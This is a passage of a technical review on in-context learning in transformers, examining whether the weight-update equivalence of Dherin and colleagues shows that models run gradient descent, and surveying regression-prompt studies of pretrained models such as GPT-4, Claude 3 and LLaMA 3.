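Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa′, so the rest of the feed-forward network receives the same input as before. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. Blocks that add their input to their output also need a change to a vector. For example, if W is the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and a′ = (2, 3), then ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (1.5, 0). This ΔW has no effect on another query with a = (0, 2), so that query generally needs a different ΔW.

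As long as a is not zero, the theorem holds for any weights, trained or random, and also for recurrent networks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the two computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶.

The theorem is too general to show which algorithm a network runs. A network that runs gradient descent, one that runs Newton's method and one that looks up the nearest example all have such a weight change. Calculating this change also requires a′, which is available only after attention has processed the examples. Dherin and colleagues make clear that the model never computes the change.

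Dherin and colleagues also describe how the equivalent weights change as each token is added to the prompt, and they write each change as a step of gradient descent. Any sequence of weight changes can be written this way. A step of size h on the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h, whose gradient is −G/h, adds G to the weights W, and G can be any matrix of the same shape as W. For example, a single weight that goes from 1 to 5 and then to 2 takes a step of size 1 on the loss −4w, followed by one on the loss 3w. Neither loss has a minimum, and each was chosen to produce a change that was already known. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient descent form is a matter of algebra. They recover a step on the squared error only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

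Researchers can always rewrite a forward pass as a weight update, whether or not the model runs an optimizer. To show that it does run one, they would have to name the objective in advance and show that successive states of the network lower it. They could also test whether the size of an update depends on the error. If the current estimate already predicts an example's label, a gradient descent step on the squared error makes no correction for that example, but the corresponding term vᵢkᵢᵀ in Dai and colleagues' formula need not be zero.

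Some of Dherin and colleagues' experiments test more than the identity. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning and lowered the error in a similar way. Given the untrained-model results, this comparison is worth repeating with random weights. In another experiment, they fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 queries that shared the same examples. With enough queries, it also worked well on new ones. Because this could have failed, it is evidence that the network applies roughly the same rule to every query, but gradient descent, Newton's method and closed-form least squares would all do that.

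### Regression prompts for pretrained models

A more direct approach is to give a pretrained language model regression problems written as text. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models were always more accurate on linear regression than three nearest-neighbor methods, which predict from the labels of the most similar examples. In a further comparison, the two Claude models beat all 70 such methods on every dataset. This is evidence that the models don't simply search for similar examples, but it doesn't favor any one of the other solvers.

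Language models can also predict using knowledge from their training. For example, a model trained on text about house prices might estimate a price from the floor area without using the examples in the prompt. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024) tests for this by comparing prompts that name the features with prompts that hide the names or randomize the labels. It compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B with ridge regression and another standard method, and leaves out smaller models such as Mistral 7B because they were too inaccurate at regression.

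Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, describe a test that comes closer to the question but report no results for it. The test would compare the error of TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, with that of one gradient descent step and GD++ on linear regression prompts. If Mistral 7B is too inaccurate, TinyLlama may well be too, and it might then match neither method. Even a close match in error would be weak evidence, because the comparison leaves out least squares and Newton's method. The paper's only reported results for pretrained models are the accuracies of GPT and Gemini models on a classification task, which don't show how the models reach their answers.

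Current language models are much stronger than any of these, so poor accuracy should be less of an obstacle. Researchers could run the same tests on them, with tripled inputs and enlarged labels, and could also change the activations in open-weight models.
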